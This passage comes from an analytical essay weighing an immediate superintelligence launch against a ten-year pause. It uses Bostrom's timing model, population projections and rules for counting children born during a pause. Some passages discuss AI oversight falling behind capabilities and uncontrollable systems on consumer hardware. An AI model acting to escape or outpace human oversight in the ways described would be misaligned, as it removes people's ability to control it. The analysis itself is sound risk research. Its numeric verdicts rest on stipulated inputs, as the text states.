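Children who have already been conceived are the same people whether we launch or wait. Pregnancy lasts about 38 weeks from conception, so at any moment about 97 million babies who will be born alive have already been conceived. They make up nearly three-quarters of the children born during a one-year pause, but 7% of those born during a ten-year pause. Wide and narrow views therefore differ on the standing of roughly 36 million children in a one-year pause and 1.24 billion in a ten-year pause.

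Some children conceived after the decision might also be the same with or without a pause. A couple in a village in Niger might not hear about a pause for weeks, and it might be much longer before their lives changed noticeably. But a successful launch would soon affect prices, news and work almost everywhere, and even small disturbances are enough to change which children are conceived.

Nobody has measured how quickly the change would spread. But suppose, generously, that every child conceived in the first year after the decision would have been conceived under either policy. That would add about 133 million children to the 97 million already on the way. Together they would be 17% of the ten-year cohort, leaving more than 1.1 billion children whose identities depend on the policy.

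### Would the number be the same?

Comparing the children place by place is simplest if the two policies lead to similar numbers of births. There is good demographic reason to expect this over ten years, as long as the launch doesn't kill everyone. Nearly all the women who will give birth by 2036 are already alive, and there are almost 2 billion women of reproductive age. The UN Population Division considers population far more predictable in the near term than technology or the economy. Its projections agree with those of two other leading research groups until about 2050, after which the three diverge.

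The projections could be wrong. Fertility has fallen faster than the UN expected in several large countries, notably China, and its forecast for the world's population in 2100 is 700 million lower than it was a decade ago. The UN also assumes that fertility will recover slightly where it is now very low, which may not happen. But such errors would mostly affect both policies alike. If births turn out 5% lower than forecast under both policies, the cohort is 5% smaller and the places still match. A difference in births caused by the policy itself, however, would upset the comparison.

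World births rarely change quickly. They peaked at 146 million in 2012 and had fallen to 132 million by 2023, a drop of less than 10% in eleven years. Between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic, they fell by about 4%. The sharpest swing in the UN's figures came as China recovered from one of the worst famines in history, when births worldwide rose by nearly 20% in two years, from 101 million in 1961 to 120 million in 1963.

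### How AI might change fertility

The best evidence on fertility after a successful launch of superintelligence comes from theory and from earlier technologies, because nobody can study it directly. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models an economy in which households decide how many children to have and firms invest in AI. When AI becomes more productive, wages rise. Higher wages make children easier to afford, but they also increase the earnings lost for each hour of childcare. The first effect is slightly stronger in the model, so fertility rises marginally. A small improvement in survival during retirement lowers fertility by about 0.2%, because people who expect longer retirements work and save more.

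The result for AI depends on how readily firms can substitute it for workers. Yango uses an elasticity of substitution of 2, and the effects on wages and fertility reverse above about 3. He considers such high values implausible, based on estimates that mostly concern older kinds of machinery. They seem much more plausible for a superintelligence that could do almost any job. The model may be a fair guide to the next few years of a pause, but it gives little reason to expect more births after a launch.

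Job losses may matter more than average incomes. Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy (2026), in *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden*, linked population registers for 1994–2017 with the spread of industrial robots. Among people with low or medium education, those more exposed to robots were less likely to have children, while among the highly educated the association was neutral or positive. These effects partly cancelled out, and the authors doubt that robots explain much of Sweden's recent fall in fertility. Alícia Adserà points to a similar problem in clerical work, where declining jobs and pay have made it harder for women with medium education to combine stable work with a family.

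If superintelligence put most people out of work, the effect on births would presumably depend on whether they still had an income. Losing a job discourages people from having children partly because it makes their future insecure. A generous guaranteed income could remove that insecurity and give parents more time.

There is some evidence that time and flexibility affect how many children people plan to have. In *Work from Home and Fertility*, Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026) asked American workers how a lasting change in their ability to work from home would affect their plans. On average, women aged 20 to 39 said they would plan to have 0.15 more children if they gained that ability and 0.10 fewer if they lost it. Using census survey data, the researchers also estimate that the lasting rise in home working led to 68,000 extra births in the United States in 2024, a little under 2% of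 the total, if the association is causal.

Technology can also affect births in ways unrelated to work. Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, used the fact that AT&T was the only American network to carry the iPhone between 2007 and 2011. They attribute 33–52% of the fall in the birth rate among American women aged 15 to 44 to the spread of the phone. They found no effect when they ran the same analysis on the coverage areas of two rival networks. Surveys suggest that people spent less time together in person and had less sex. This is the strongest evidence here that a popular technology can noticeably reduce births, and AI companions might do the same. But a pause on frontier AI would leave today's chatbots in place, so only the additional effect of more advanced systems would count as a difference between pausing and not pausing.

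### How large a difference would matter

Suppose that births over the decade were 5% lower after a successful early launch than during a pause, or 67 million fewer children. On Thomas's rule, the 67 million extra children born during the pause would be in excess, and we would compare the other 1.27 billion places as before. The cohort would have 5% less weight in the decision, which is well within the uncertainty about everything else.

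On the existence-counting rule, the missing children matter more, but longer lives can make up for them. If 5% fewer children are born, their lives need to be only 5.3% longer to keep the total the same. That is about four years for someone who would otherwise live to 74. Anyone who expects superintelligence to add decades to people's lives can therefore ignore a difference of this size.

The difference could be much larger if a successful launch stopped ageing. Many people have children in their twenties and thirties because they can't safely put it off for long. If women could have healthy babies at sixty or ninety, many couples might wait, and births might halve for ten years even if everybody eventually had as many children as they would have had anyway. We can't estimate how likely this is from studies of robots or phones. Births could also rise, since people who are now too old to have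 children might decide to have more.

If births did halve, about 670 million of the children born during a pause would have no counterpart born in the same years after an early launch. Under Thomas's rule, the cohort's weight would fall by half. We could match some of them with children born later, but then we would be comparing generations rather than birth years. For a decade's births, it seems reasonable to assume equal numbers and treat mass postponement as the main way that assumption could be badly wrong.

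### Births that a catastrophe would prevent

The assumption fails completely if an early launch kills everyone. No children would be born in 2031 or any other year after the launch. A prevented birth is one that would have happened if not for a catastrophe. The 97 million babies already on the way would also never be born, but we count them among the dead because we are grouping them with the living.

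For the 1.24 billion children who have not yet been conceived but would be born by the end of a ten-year pause, the four possible outcomes look like this:

| | How many are born | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now, success | About 1.24 billion | They are born after the danger has passed |
| Launch now, failure | None | They never exist |
| Wait ten years, success | About 1.24 billion | They live through the launch, the oldest of them at nine |
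| Wait ten years, failure | About 1.24 billion | Those still alive at the launch die in it |

The number of children is the same only across outcomes in which humanity survives until they are born. Waiting meets that condition even if the later launch fails, provided nothing else kills everyone before the births.

We therefore can't assume that each of these 1.24 billion children has a counterpart if we launch now. If the launch fails, none of them has one, and existence-counting and existence-neutral views disagree about whether that is a loss.

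Even a moderate launch risk greatly reduces the expected number of births. If the risk today were 20%, to take an illustrative figure, launching now would reduce the expected number of these births by about 250 million, from 1.24 billion to 990 million. This 20% reduction is more than twice the percentage fall in annual births worldwide between 2012 and 2023.

A failed launch would also prevent later generations from being born, whether it came now or in 2036. The UN projects about 8 billion births between 2037 and 2100, almost as many people as are alive today.

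## Setting the figures for risk, mortality and benefit

Bostrom's model has a parameter for every figure we need to compare launching now with waiting, but it covers only people alive today, so we need to make some changes to include children born during a pause.

### The model for people alive today

The simplest version of Bostrom's model has two options, launching at once and never launching. People alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. If the launch risk is p, launching gives them (1 − p) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as p is below about 97%.

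That figure has attracted a lot of attention, but it marks only the point at which launching stops raising life expectancy, and it compares launching with never launching. Most people who want a pause want to launch later, at a lower risk. So Bostrom lets the launch happen at any time t, in years from now, and works out people's expected remaining years:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

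The symbols mean the following:

- m0 is the yearly risk of death before the launch. An average of 40 remaining years makes it 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m1 is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- p0 is the launch risk today.
- r is the rate at which safety work lowers the launch risk. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year makes r about 0.105.

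The share of people still alive at the launch is e^(−m0·t), and the launch risk by then is p0·e^(−r·t). The first part of the formula is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second part is their chance of reaching the launch, times the launch's chance of success, times 1,400 years.

Suppose the launch risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. Launching now gives people alive today 700 more years on average. If we wait 9.4 years, 79% of them are still alive and the risk is down to 19%. Averaged over everyone alive today, that gives about 8 years before the launch and 901 after it, or roughly 910 in all.

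To find the best date, we can ask whether it is worth waiting a little longer once the risk has fallen to some level P. In another year, safety work removes about r × P of risk, which is worth r × P × 1,400 years to each person, and everyone who survives gets a year of ordinary life. But a fraction m0 of people die, and each loses a (1 − P) chance of 1,400 years. The gains and losses are equal when

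r·P/m1 + 1 = m0·(1 − P)/m1, which gives P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

We should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once it gets there. Since the risk at time t is p0·e^(−r·t), the best date is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0·(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If the risk is already below the threshold, the formula gives a negative number and we should launch at once. With no safety progress, r is zero and the threshold is 97%, the same as before.

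The table shows the best waiting times that Bostrom reports for several starting risks, along with the threshold for each rate of progress.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch once risk is down to | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
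| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the paper also prints 14.3 years, but its formula gives 31.4.)

Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours a fairly early one because the work is soon done. The ideal wait is longest when progress falls between these extremes. The exact dates don't deserve much weight, though. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, launching now gives people 1,120 years on average, and the ideal wait of eight months adds less than one year to that.

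### Why the model makes waiting look too costly

Assuming a constant risk of death, which economists call "perpetual youth", keeps the algebra simple because remaining life expectancy is the same at every age. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) extends Blanchard's 1985 model, which makes this assumption, and calls Blanchard's model elegant "even if not fully realistic".

The model's unrealistic mortality rate of 2.5% a year matters a great deal for a ten-year pause. At that rate, more than 200 million of the people now alive would die in the first year, but the actual number is about 62 million. Over ten years, 1.8 billion of them (22%) would die, while the UN's projections imply about 650 million (8%).

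Assuming a constant risk of death gets the timing of deaths wrong. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die several decades from now, but a constant risk puts many of those deaths in the next few years. The average of 40 remaining years of life doesn't cause this error. Bostrom gets that figure by subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth and rounding, and if anything it is a little low, since today's death rates imply about 45.

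The actual death rate is about 0.75% a year. If we put that into the condition for waiting a little longer, and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, it is worth waiting until the risk is down to 6%, rather than 19%. The death rate will rise as today's population grows older, but not by much in ten years. So even for people alive today, the best waits are longer than the table suggests, and a calculation for a ten-year pause should use the UN's survival figures instead of a constant 2.5%.

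### What changes for children

For a child born during the pause, the clock starts at birth. A girl born in 2031 can't die of ordinary causes in 2028, and by a launch at the end of 2036 she has faced only about five years of ordinary risk. If she is born b years from now and the launch comes T years from now, after her birth, her expected lifespan is

C(b, T) = Y(T − b) + S(T − b) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·T)) · 1,400,

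where S(a) is the share of newborns who reach age a, and Y(a) is the average time a newborn lives up to that age. This has the same form as Bostrom's formula, with real survival rates for children in place of a constant risk. The launch risk still depends on T, because safety work starts now and not at her birth.

Children die at a much lower rate than 2.5% a year. At that rate, 12% of newborns would die before the age of five, but the world figure is 3.7%, and very few children die in the years just after that. In a ten-year pause, a constant 2.5% rate would mean about 150 million deaths in the pause cohort before the launch, more than three times as many as the UN projects. About 96% of the cohort should be alive at launch.

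Children also have more years of life to lose. Without superintelligence, a newborn can expect to live 74 years, while the average person alive today has 45 left. This difference matters much more if superintelligence would extend life only modestly. If success would give everyone 1,400 years, launching is better than never launching at a risk of up to 97% for the average person and 95% for a newborn, which is almost the same. Bostrom also considers a success that gives people only 20 extra years, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to cure. The average person should then accept a risk of up to 31%, but a newborn no more than 21%.

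The formula for C covers only a child born before the launch. If the launch comes first and succeeds, she has 1,400 years of life from birth. If it fails, she is never born, and the score for that depends on the version of the wide view.

### Clancy's one-year pause in science

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, models a different pause and provides a useful precedent for tracking people by birth date. The model compares a world in which science continues with one in which it stops for a year. Science makes later generations richer and healthier, but it may also bring forward the day when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. Clancy calls the period after that day the time of perils, and expects it to begin about fifteen years from now if science continues. Everyone's yearly risk of death then rises by d. Stopping science for a year would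 postpone that rise by a year.

In a simple version of the trade-off, a parent has a child just as the perils begin. An extra year of science exposes the child to one more year of danger. If the child dies in that year, which has probability d, the grandchild is never born either, so the expected loss is 2d lives. The benefit goes to the grandchild, whose life is about 0.125% better because of higher income and 0.261% better because of better health. The expected loss equals the benefit when d is half the sum of these percentages, or roughly 0.2%.

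In Clancy's first full model, the population grows at a steady rate and the break-even value of d is 0.1545%. The model weights the welfare lost when someone is never born and when someone dies early equally. Clancy doubted that this was right, and built a second version with 130 million births every year under both policies, so that all the losses from worse health come from earlier deaths.

In that version, the number of people of a given age in a given year is the number of births in their birth year, multiplied by the share who have survived ordinary causes of death and the share who have survived the new danger. For ordinary survival, Clancy fitted a curve to US actuarial tables, using Americans born in 1926 as a proxy for people born worldwide in 1950. The share who survive the new danger is (1 − d) raised to the power of the number of years they have been exposed to it. That number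 is the years since the perils began for people born before then, and their age for people born later.

Postponing the danger helps only people born before it starts, because everyone born afterwards spends their whole life in it either way. The break-even d falls a little, to 0.1315%. The estimated value of science falls much further, mainly because this version also assumes that medical progress slows down. If there were no perils, a dollar spent on science would do 69 times, rather than 331 times, as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

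Clancy estimated d from a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, debated existential risks with subject experts. The superforecasters' answers imply a d of 0.0021%, and the biosecurity experts' answers imply 0.0385%. Both are well below the break-even, so if we count only ordinary deaths, science should continue.

The extinction risk is harder to set. The experts' answers imply a yearly risk of about 0.023% during the perils, over 140 times the superforecasters' 0.00016%. In the version that tracks birth dates, the pause is better on the experts' figure if the future after a great break with past trends, such as transformative AI, is worth more than about 95 years of the present world's welfare. On the superforecasters' figure, that future would have to be worth nearly 19,000 years. Only fourteen biosecurity experts took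 part, which is a small sample for a figure that affects the result so much.

The method of following each birth year through time also works for a pause on AI, but the number of births can't be held fixed, because a failed launch prevents every later birth. Clancy handles extinction with a separate term for the value of the whole lost future, including people who would never be born, and so in effect takes the existence-counting side.

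### How likely a launch is to fail

There are many published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, but few concern a superintelligence launched today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio in 2023 put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%. Dario Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

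*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when it would be in a country's own interest to stop, using a catastrophe risk of 15%. According to its summary of the evidence, median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of permanent loss of human control. The 15% is a reasonable judgement, but it doesn't follow from these numbers, because the share of researchers who gave at least 10% doesn't determine the average.

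Most of these estimates also count disasters that some or all of humanity would survive, so they overstate the chance that a launch kills everyone. But the forecasters were presumably thinking of AI as companies will build it, after more years of safety work, so their estimates understate the risk of launching today. The estimates are also getting old, and the newer papers mostly repeat figures from 2023.

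McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, asked a question closer to ours: how likely would a superintelligence created that year be to cause an existential catastrophe? The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated a 10% chance of such a catastrophe from AI this century, assuming people work hard to prevent it. McAleese thought the risk might be 90% or more if nobody had worked on AI safety. Since people had done some work, but not much, he settled on 50% and called it very uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, at the other extreme from the 5% forecasts, regard disaster as almost certain.

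A launch risk of 20% is a fair round number for examples, though someone who takes "today" literally might well choose a higher one. Because the range is so wide, calculating the break-even risk is more useful. This is the launch risk today at which launching now and waiting are equally good, and readers can compare it with their own estimate.

### How fast safety work lowers the risk

The rate of safety progress has even less evidence behind it. Bostrom tries rates from zero to 99% a year to show the range of possibilities, without arguing for any of them. McAleese guesses that a year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so it would take fifty years to get from 50% to near zero. He expects progress to be roughly linear because growing numbers of researchers and more relevant experiments will offset diminishing returns.

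On McAleese's guesses, changing the death rate alone can change whether we should wait. Waiting another year lowers a 50% launch risk by one percentage point, which is worth 14 years of life per person, and adds a year of ordinary life, for a total gain of 15 years. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, the loss from deaths during that year averages 17.5 years per person across the population, so we should launch. At the actual rate of 0.75%, the loss averages about 5 years, so we should wait.

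In a more detailed model, Bostrom supposes that progress speeds up once someone has built a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then test it and use it to help with their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. This leaves 52% of the original risk after sixteen months and 38% after ten years. A steady fall of 10% a year leaves a similar share after ten years, 35%, but in the detailed model most of the reduction comes in the first sixteen months.

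That is why Bostrom favours getting quickly to a system that is ready and then pausing briefly. If such a system already exists and the launch risk is 20%, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years. If it is 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years. If the system is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, it is best to skip the five years if possible and still pause for 1.3. (These versions also discount the future, count life after a success as twice as good and give later years of life diminishing value.)

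A pause on frontier AI may stop anyone from building the system, which would leave researchers with only earlier models to study. For that stage, Bostrom uses a fall in risk of 5% or 10% a year, which would leave 60% or 35% of today's risk after ten years. The 10% rate is therefore a middling assumption if researchers already have the finished system and an optimistic one if they don't.

We can also learn how dangerous a system is by waiting, even if waiting doesn't make it safer. Bostrom's model assumes that a system's risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and that researchers run another test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it brings the average launch forward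 from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, because systems that keep passing can be launched sooner. When we expect to learn more, the best plan is a rule for deciding when to launch based on test results, rather than a fixed launch date.

All of this assumes that the risk falls. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that. In its model, AI systems do research both on making AI more capable and on overseeing it, with a fixed share of their labour going to oversight. As capabilities grow rapidly, oversight may fall ever further behind, keep pace or pull ahead, depending on how strongly progress in each kind of research speeds up further progress of the same kind. Except in the borderline case, changing the share of labour for oversight alters the timing but not the outcome.

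A pause could help here by holding capabilities fixed. If we fix them in the paper's equation, oversight keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year, so a constant percentage fall in launch risk is probably too optimistic for a long pause. Capabilities also may not stay fixed. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, ending it might bring a sudden and more dangerous leap in capabilities.

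### Other dangers during a pause

Something else might kill us while we wait. McAleese uses Bostrom's earlier distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as we remain vulnerable, and step risks, which come all at once, as when a superintelligence is launched. A safe superintelligence could protect us from most state risks. If survival is all we care about, a year's delay makes sense as long as it lowers the launch risk by more than it adds in other risks.

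McAleese notes that, on Ord's figures, natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001% a year to existential risk, whereas he hopes a year of safety work would remove one percentage point. Human-made dangers are much larger than natural ones. Ord put the total chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, including one in ten from AI. Clancy takes the difference to imply a yearly risk of about 0.08% from everything else, or 0.8% over ten years. Over the same period, safety work that cut launch risk by 10% a year would lower a 20% risk by 13 percentage points.

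Extinction during the pause would also prevent births. At a risk of 0.08% a year, the expected loss is about 5 million of the 1.24 billion children not yet conceived, compared with roughly 250 million from launching now at a 20% risk.

Pandemics that most people survive would raise ordinary mortality. The superforecasters in Clancy's source gave a 1.5% chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2050, and the biosecurity experts gave 8%. Clancy's two estimates of the present yearly risk of dying this way are 0.002% and 0.0075%. Even the higher one is only about a hundredth of ordinary mortality, which is about 0.75%.

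These forecasts could be out of date, since AI is making it easier to do dangerous biology. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time a superintelligence becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, because of new weapons, political turmoil or war. In the scenario with a system ready to launch, doubling the death rate from 2.5% to 5% shortens the best pause at an 80% risk from 6.3 years to 2.6. But 5% is nearly seven times the actual rate, so the danger would have to be extreme to shorten the pause this much.

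### Health with and without superintelligence

Medicine will keep improving during a pause. Clancy notes that before the pandemic, world life expectancy had been rising by about a third of a year annually, so a decade at that pace would add a little over three years. AI short of superintelligence might speed this up, and today's models could still be used during a pause on frontier systems.

However, that is unlikely to change the death rate much within ten years. Bostrom points out that new treatments have to get through clinical trials and then reach large numbers of people. Clancy estimates that discoveries take about twenty years to become useful technology in rich countries, and that the world as a whole is some 48 years behind the leading countries in life expectancy. Most children in the pause cohort will be born in countries far behind the leaders.

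The exception is a treatment for ageing. Bostrom imagines that we become confident medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. We could then wait fifty years for a very safe launch and lose fewer people than we would in ten years at current death rates. The prospect alone would justify waiting, because most people would expect to live until the launch. In the scenario where a system is ready and its risk is 50%, cutting the death rate to 1 in 1,400 lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, and to 14.9 if we also discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

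The figure of 1,400 years of life after a successful launch rests on a measured death rate and the large assumption that people would stay at that rate for ever. In rich countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. At a constant rate of about 0.07%, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or make it possible to upload minds.

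But the model also applies the new death rate to everyone from launch, which isn't conservative. If treatments took decades to spread, as they have in the past, many of today's adults would die before they benefited. Most children born in the 2030s could outlive the delay, so a slow spread would increase their share of the benefits.

### Which figures are solid

The inputs differ widely in how well evidence supports them, and we should vary the stipulated ones rather than trust them.

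| Input | Figure for a ten-year pause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths today | 62 million a year | Measured |
| Ordinary years left | 45 on average; 74 for a newborn | Calculated from measured death rates |
| People alive today who reach the end of 2036 | 92% | Forecast, reliable |
| Pause cohort alive at the end of 2036 | 96% | Forecast, reliable |
| Gain in life expectancy without superintelligence | About 3 years in ten | Past trend, extended |
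| Other extinction risks | 0.08% a year | Expert judgement |
| Launch risk today | 20%, with 5% to 50% or more defensible | Expert judgement |
| Yearly fall in launch risk | 10%, with 1% to 50% worth trying | Stipulated |
| Years of life after a success | 1,400, or 20 extra years as a cautious case | Stipulated |

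## Working out the verdict on a ten-year pause

Suppose that we must either launch now or launch in exactly ten years. The example below is an original illustration. It combines Bostrom's timing model with Thomas's rule, and neither of them has endorsed the results. It uses round figures:

- The launch risk today is p, and it falls by 10% a year, so 35% of it is left after ten years.
- There are 8.2 billion people alive. Before the launch they die at a rate of 2.5% a year, and after a successful launch they live another 1,400 years on average.
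- If we wait, 1.3 billion children are born before the launch. If we launch now and succeed, the same number are born over the same ten years.
- Births come at a steady rate, so the children of the pause are five years old on average when the launch comes. None of them dies before then.
- All the lives are good, and a year of life counts equally whoever lives it and whenever it comes.

The 2.5% death rate is about three times the real one, but it makes the first results comparable with Bostrom's. Once the rules are clear, we can put in real death rates, which lowers every break-even risk by more than half. Counting the 97 million babies already on the way among the living would change the results by less than a third of a percentage point.

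### Counting only people alive today

If we launch now, people alive today can expect 1,400 × (1 − p) more years on average. If we wait, 22% of them die before the launch. Averaged over everyone, that leaves about 9 years before the launch and 1,090 × (1 − 0.349p) after it, or 1,099 − 380p in total. The options are equally good when

1,400 − 1,400p = 1,099 − 380p, which gives p = 301/1,020 = 29.5%.

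So if only the living count, we should launch now when today's risk is below 29.5% and wait when it is higher. (A shorter pause might beat both options, but the choice here is between these two.)

This section applies every rule to the same starting risk, 30%. At that risk, launching now gives people alive today 980 more years on average. Waiting cuts the risk to 10.5% and gives them 985. The difference of about five years each for 8.2 billion people comes to 42 billion life-years in favour of waiting. That margin is narrow, since raising today's launch risk by one percentage point would add 84 billion life-years to the case for waiting.

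Replying to critics under the forum version of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance behind this sum all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view. Anyone who holds a wide view has to add the children born during the pause to the sum, and the result depends on how they do it.

### If a prevented birth is a loss

On an existence-counting view, we treat a child who never exists as having zero years of life, and add up the expected years under each option. For each place in the cohort, the sums are:

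- Launch now: 1,400 × (1 − p)
- Wait: 5 + 1,400 × (1 − 0.349p), or 1,405 − 488p

Waiting is therefore better by 912p + 5 years per child, which is positive at any launch risk. The case for hurrying rests on people who would die of ordinary causes before a later launch. In this example, no child born during the pause does, so waiting ten years does these children no harm and spares them the risk of an early catastrophe.

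Adding the two groups together, the options are equally good when

8.2 × (1,020p − 301) + 1.3 × (912p + 5) = 0, which gives p = 25.8%.

Counting the children born during the pause lowers the break-even risk by 3.7 percentage points, which favours caution. The effect isn't larger because people already alive outnumber these children by more than six to one.

If the risk today is between 25.8% and 29.5%, counting the children born during the pause reverses the verdict. At 28%, for example, people alive today would lose 15 years each by waiting, or 125 billion life-years in total, but the children would gain 260 years each, or 338 billion in total, so we should wait.

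If we gave the cohort's years half weight, as someone with a Two-Tier View might, the break-even risk would be 27.5%. The effect is smaller but still favours caution.

### If a prevented birth is no loss

Thomas's wide, hard rule leads in the other direction. The living exist under both options, so we compare their expected years as before. The children are contingent people, different ones under each policy, and we compare them by expected number and average life. With a 30% risk today, the figures are:

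| | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of births | 910 million | 1.3 billion |
| Average life of those born | 1,400 years | 1,259 years |
| Number matched | 910 million | 910 million |
| Number left over | None | 390 million |

A failed launch today prevents the children from being born, so it reduces their number but not the average length of their lives. If the launch fails in ten years instead, the children have already been born and it kills them, which lowers the average but not the number. This rule counts a lower average against an option, but not a smaller number of good lives.

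The matched number is (1 − p) × 1.3 billion. Each matched child does worse by 141 years if we wait, which comes to 129 billion life-years against waiting. The 390 million lives left over would contain another 491 billion life-years, but we ignore them because they are good lives in excess. The living favoured waiting by only 42 billion life-years, so the rule requires us to launch now.

In general, the cohort adds

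1.3 × (1 − p) × [(1,405 − 488p) − 1,400]

billion life-years to the case for waiting. The amount is negative whenever today's risk is above 1%. The break-even risk for everybody together rises to 31.1%, which is 1.6 points towards speed.

The rule gives a stranger result when applied only to the cohort. Suppose today's risk is 99%. Launching now gives 13 million expected births and 1,400 years to each child born, while waiting gives 1.3 billion births and an average of 922 years. The rule still requires us to launch now, although almost certainly none of these children would then be born. At that risk, the interests of people already alive would outweigh the children's, so the rule as a whole doesn't recommend a near-certain catastrophe. Even so, it is hard to believe that the children's interests count in favour of launching.

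Thomas discusses a small case from the philosopher Melinda Roberts that has the same structure. We can give Eve a roughly even chance of existing at welfare level 10, or make certain that she exists at level 9. Roberts thinks we may do either, and Thomas finds this plausible, but a hard view requires the gamble.

### Matching the children state by state

The figure of 129 billion life-years depends on comparing children across different states of the world. It compares children who get 1,400 years each after a successful launch today with the average child of the pause, and that average includes children who die in a failed launch in 2036. But perhaps the later launch fails only in states where today's launch would also have failed, and so would not have given any child a long life.

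We can take account of this by applying the riskless version of the rule within each state and then averaging the results. Assume that any launch that would be safe today would also be safe in ten years. With a risk of 30% today and 10.5% later, there are then three possible states:

| Today's launch would | The later launch would | Chance | Children if we launch now | Children if we wait | Difference that counts |
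|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed | Succeed | 70% | 1,400 years each | 1,405 years each | 5 years each, for waiting |
| Fail | Succeed | 19.5% | Never born | 1,405 years each | None |
| Fail | Fail | 10.5% | Never born | 5 years each | None |

In the last two states, there is nobody under the other option to compare the children with, and their lives are good, though very short in the last row. We therefore ignore the children in those states. That leaves only five years per child in the first state, and even those result from the model's assumption that everyone gets 1,400 more years from the launch, whatever their age.

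The cohort now adds less than 5 billion life-years to the case for waiting, and the break-even risk is 29.4%, almost the same as when only people already alive are counted.

The verdict depends on how the outcomes of the two launches are correlated. If they were independent, there would be a 7.3% chance that today's launch would succeed and the later one would fail. In that case, every child would lose about 1,400 years because of the wait. With independent outcomes, the break-even risk would be 31.1%, the same as under Thomas's rule.

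Correlation makes no difference under Thomas's own rule. He gets the comparison of averages by pairing as many contingent people as possible and treating every such pairing as equally likely. With risk, this in effect pairs a child born after a successful launch today with a random child of the pause. About one in ten of those children die in the later launch, and it doesn't matter in which states they die. Correlation is also irrelevant on the existence-counting view, where we add up expected years. Correlation does matter when we match state by state, because we discard surplus good lives separately in each state. It determines how many of the later deaths are in states where we discard the children anyway.

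### How closely the two launches are linked

Perfect correlation would make sense if success depended entirely on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe and if safety knowledge were never lost, because ten more years of work could then only help.

A weaker link is more realistic, and Bostrom's model of safety testing suggests how it might arise. In that model, a system's true risk has seven equally likely values, which average 50%. Suppose the true risk falls by 10% a year and the outcomes of the two launches are independent given the true risk. The later launch then fails 17% of the time overall, but only 7% of the time in states where today's launch would have succeeded, because a success today would be evidence that the problem was easy. With this much correlation, the cohort's effect would be between the two extremes.

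A pause could also turn a safe launch into a fatal one. Bostrom lists several ways this might happen. Development could move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety research. If the pause lasted long enough, dangerous systems might run on ordinary consumer hardware, where nobody could control them.

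In the example, the five extra years per child balance a chance of about 0.25% that waiting ruins a launch that would have succeeded today. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher should conclude that, on state-by-state matching, the children of the pause count in favour of launching now. The effect is still small, since each further percentage point of this chance raises the break-even risk by only about 0.2 points if we hold the overall risk of the later launch fixed.

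The result also depends on treating a catastrophe as all or nothing. Bostrom notes that we could read the launch risk as the expected share of humanity that dies. If a launch today would certainly kill 30% of people and reduce births in proportion, and a launch in ten years would certainly kill 10.5%, there would be only one state. Launching now would lead to 910 million births with 1,400 years of life each, and waiting would lead to 1.3 billion births with an average of 1,259 years. Matching within that state gives the same answer as Thomas's rule, with a break-even risk of 31.1%.

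### Should correlation matter?

The case for matching state by state is that the children seem to give us no reason to hurry in any of the three states. If we knew today's launch would succeed, we would expect the later one to succeed too, and the children would do about equally well either way. If we knew today's launch would fail, launching now would not help any child. It seems odd that the children should give us a reason to hurry just because we don't know whether today's launch would succeed.

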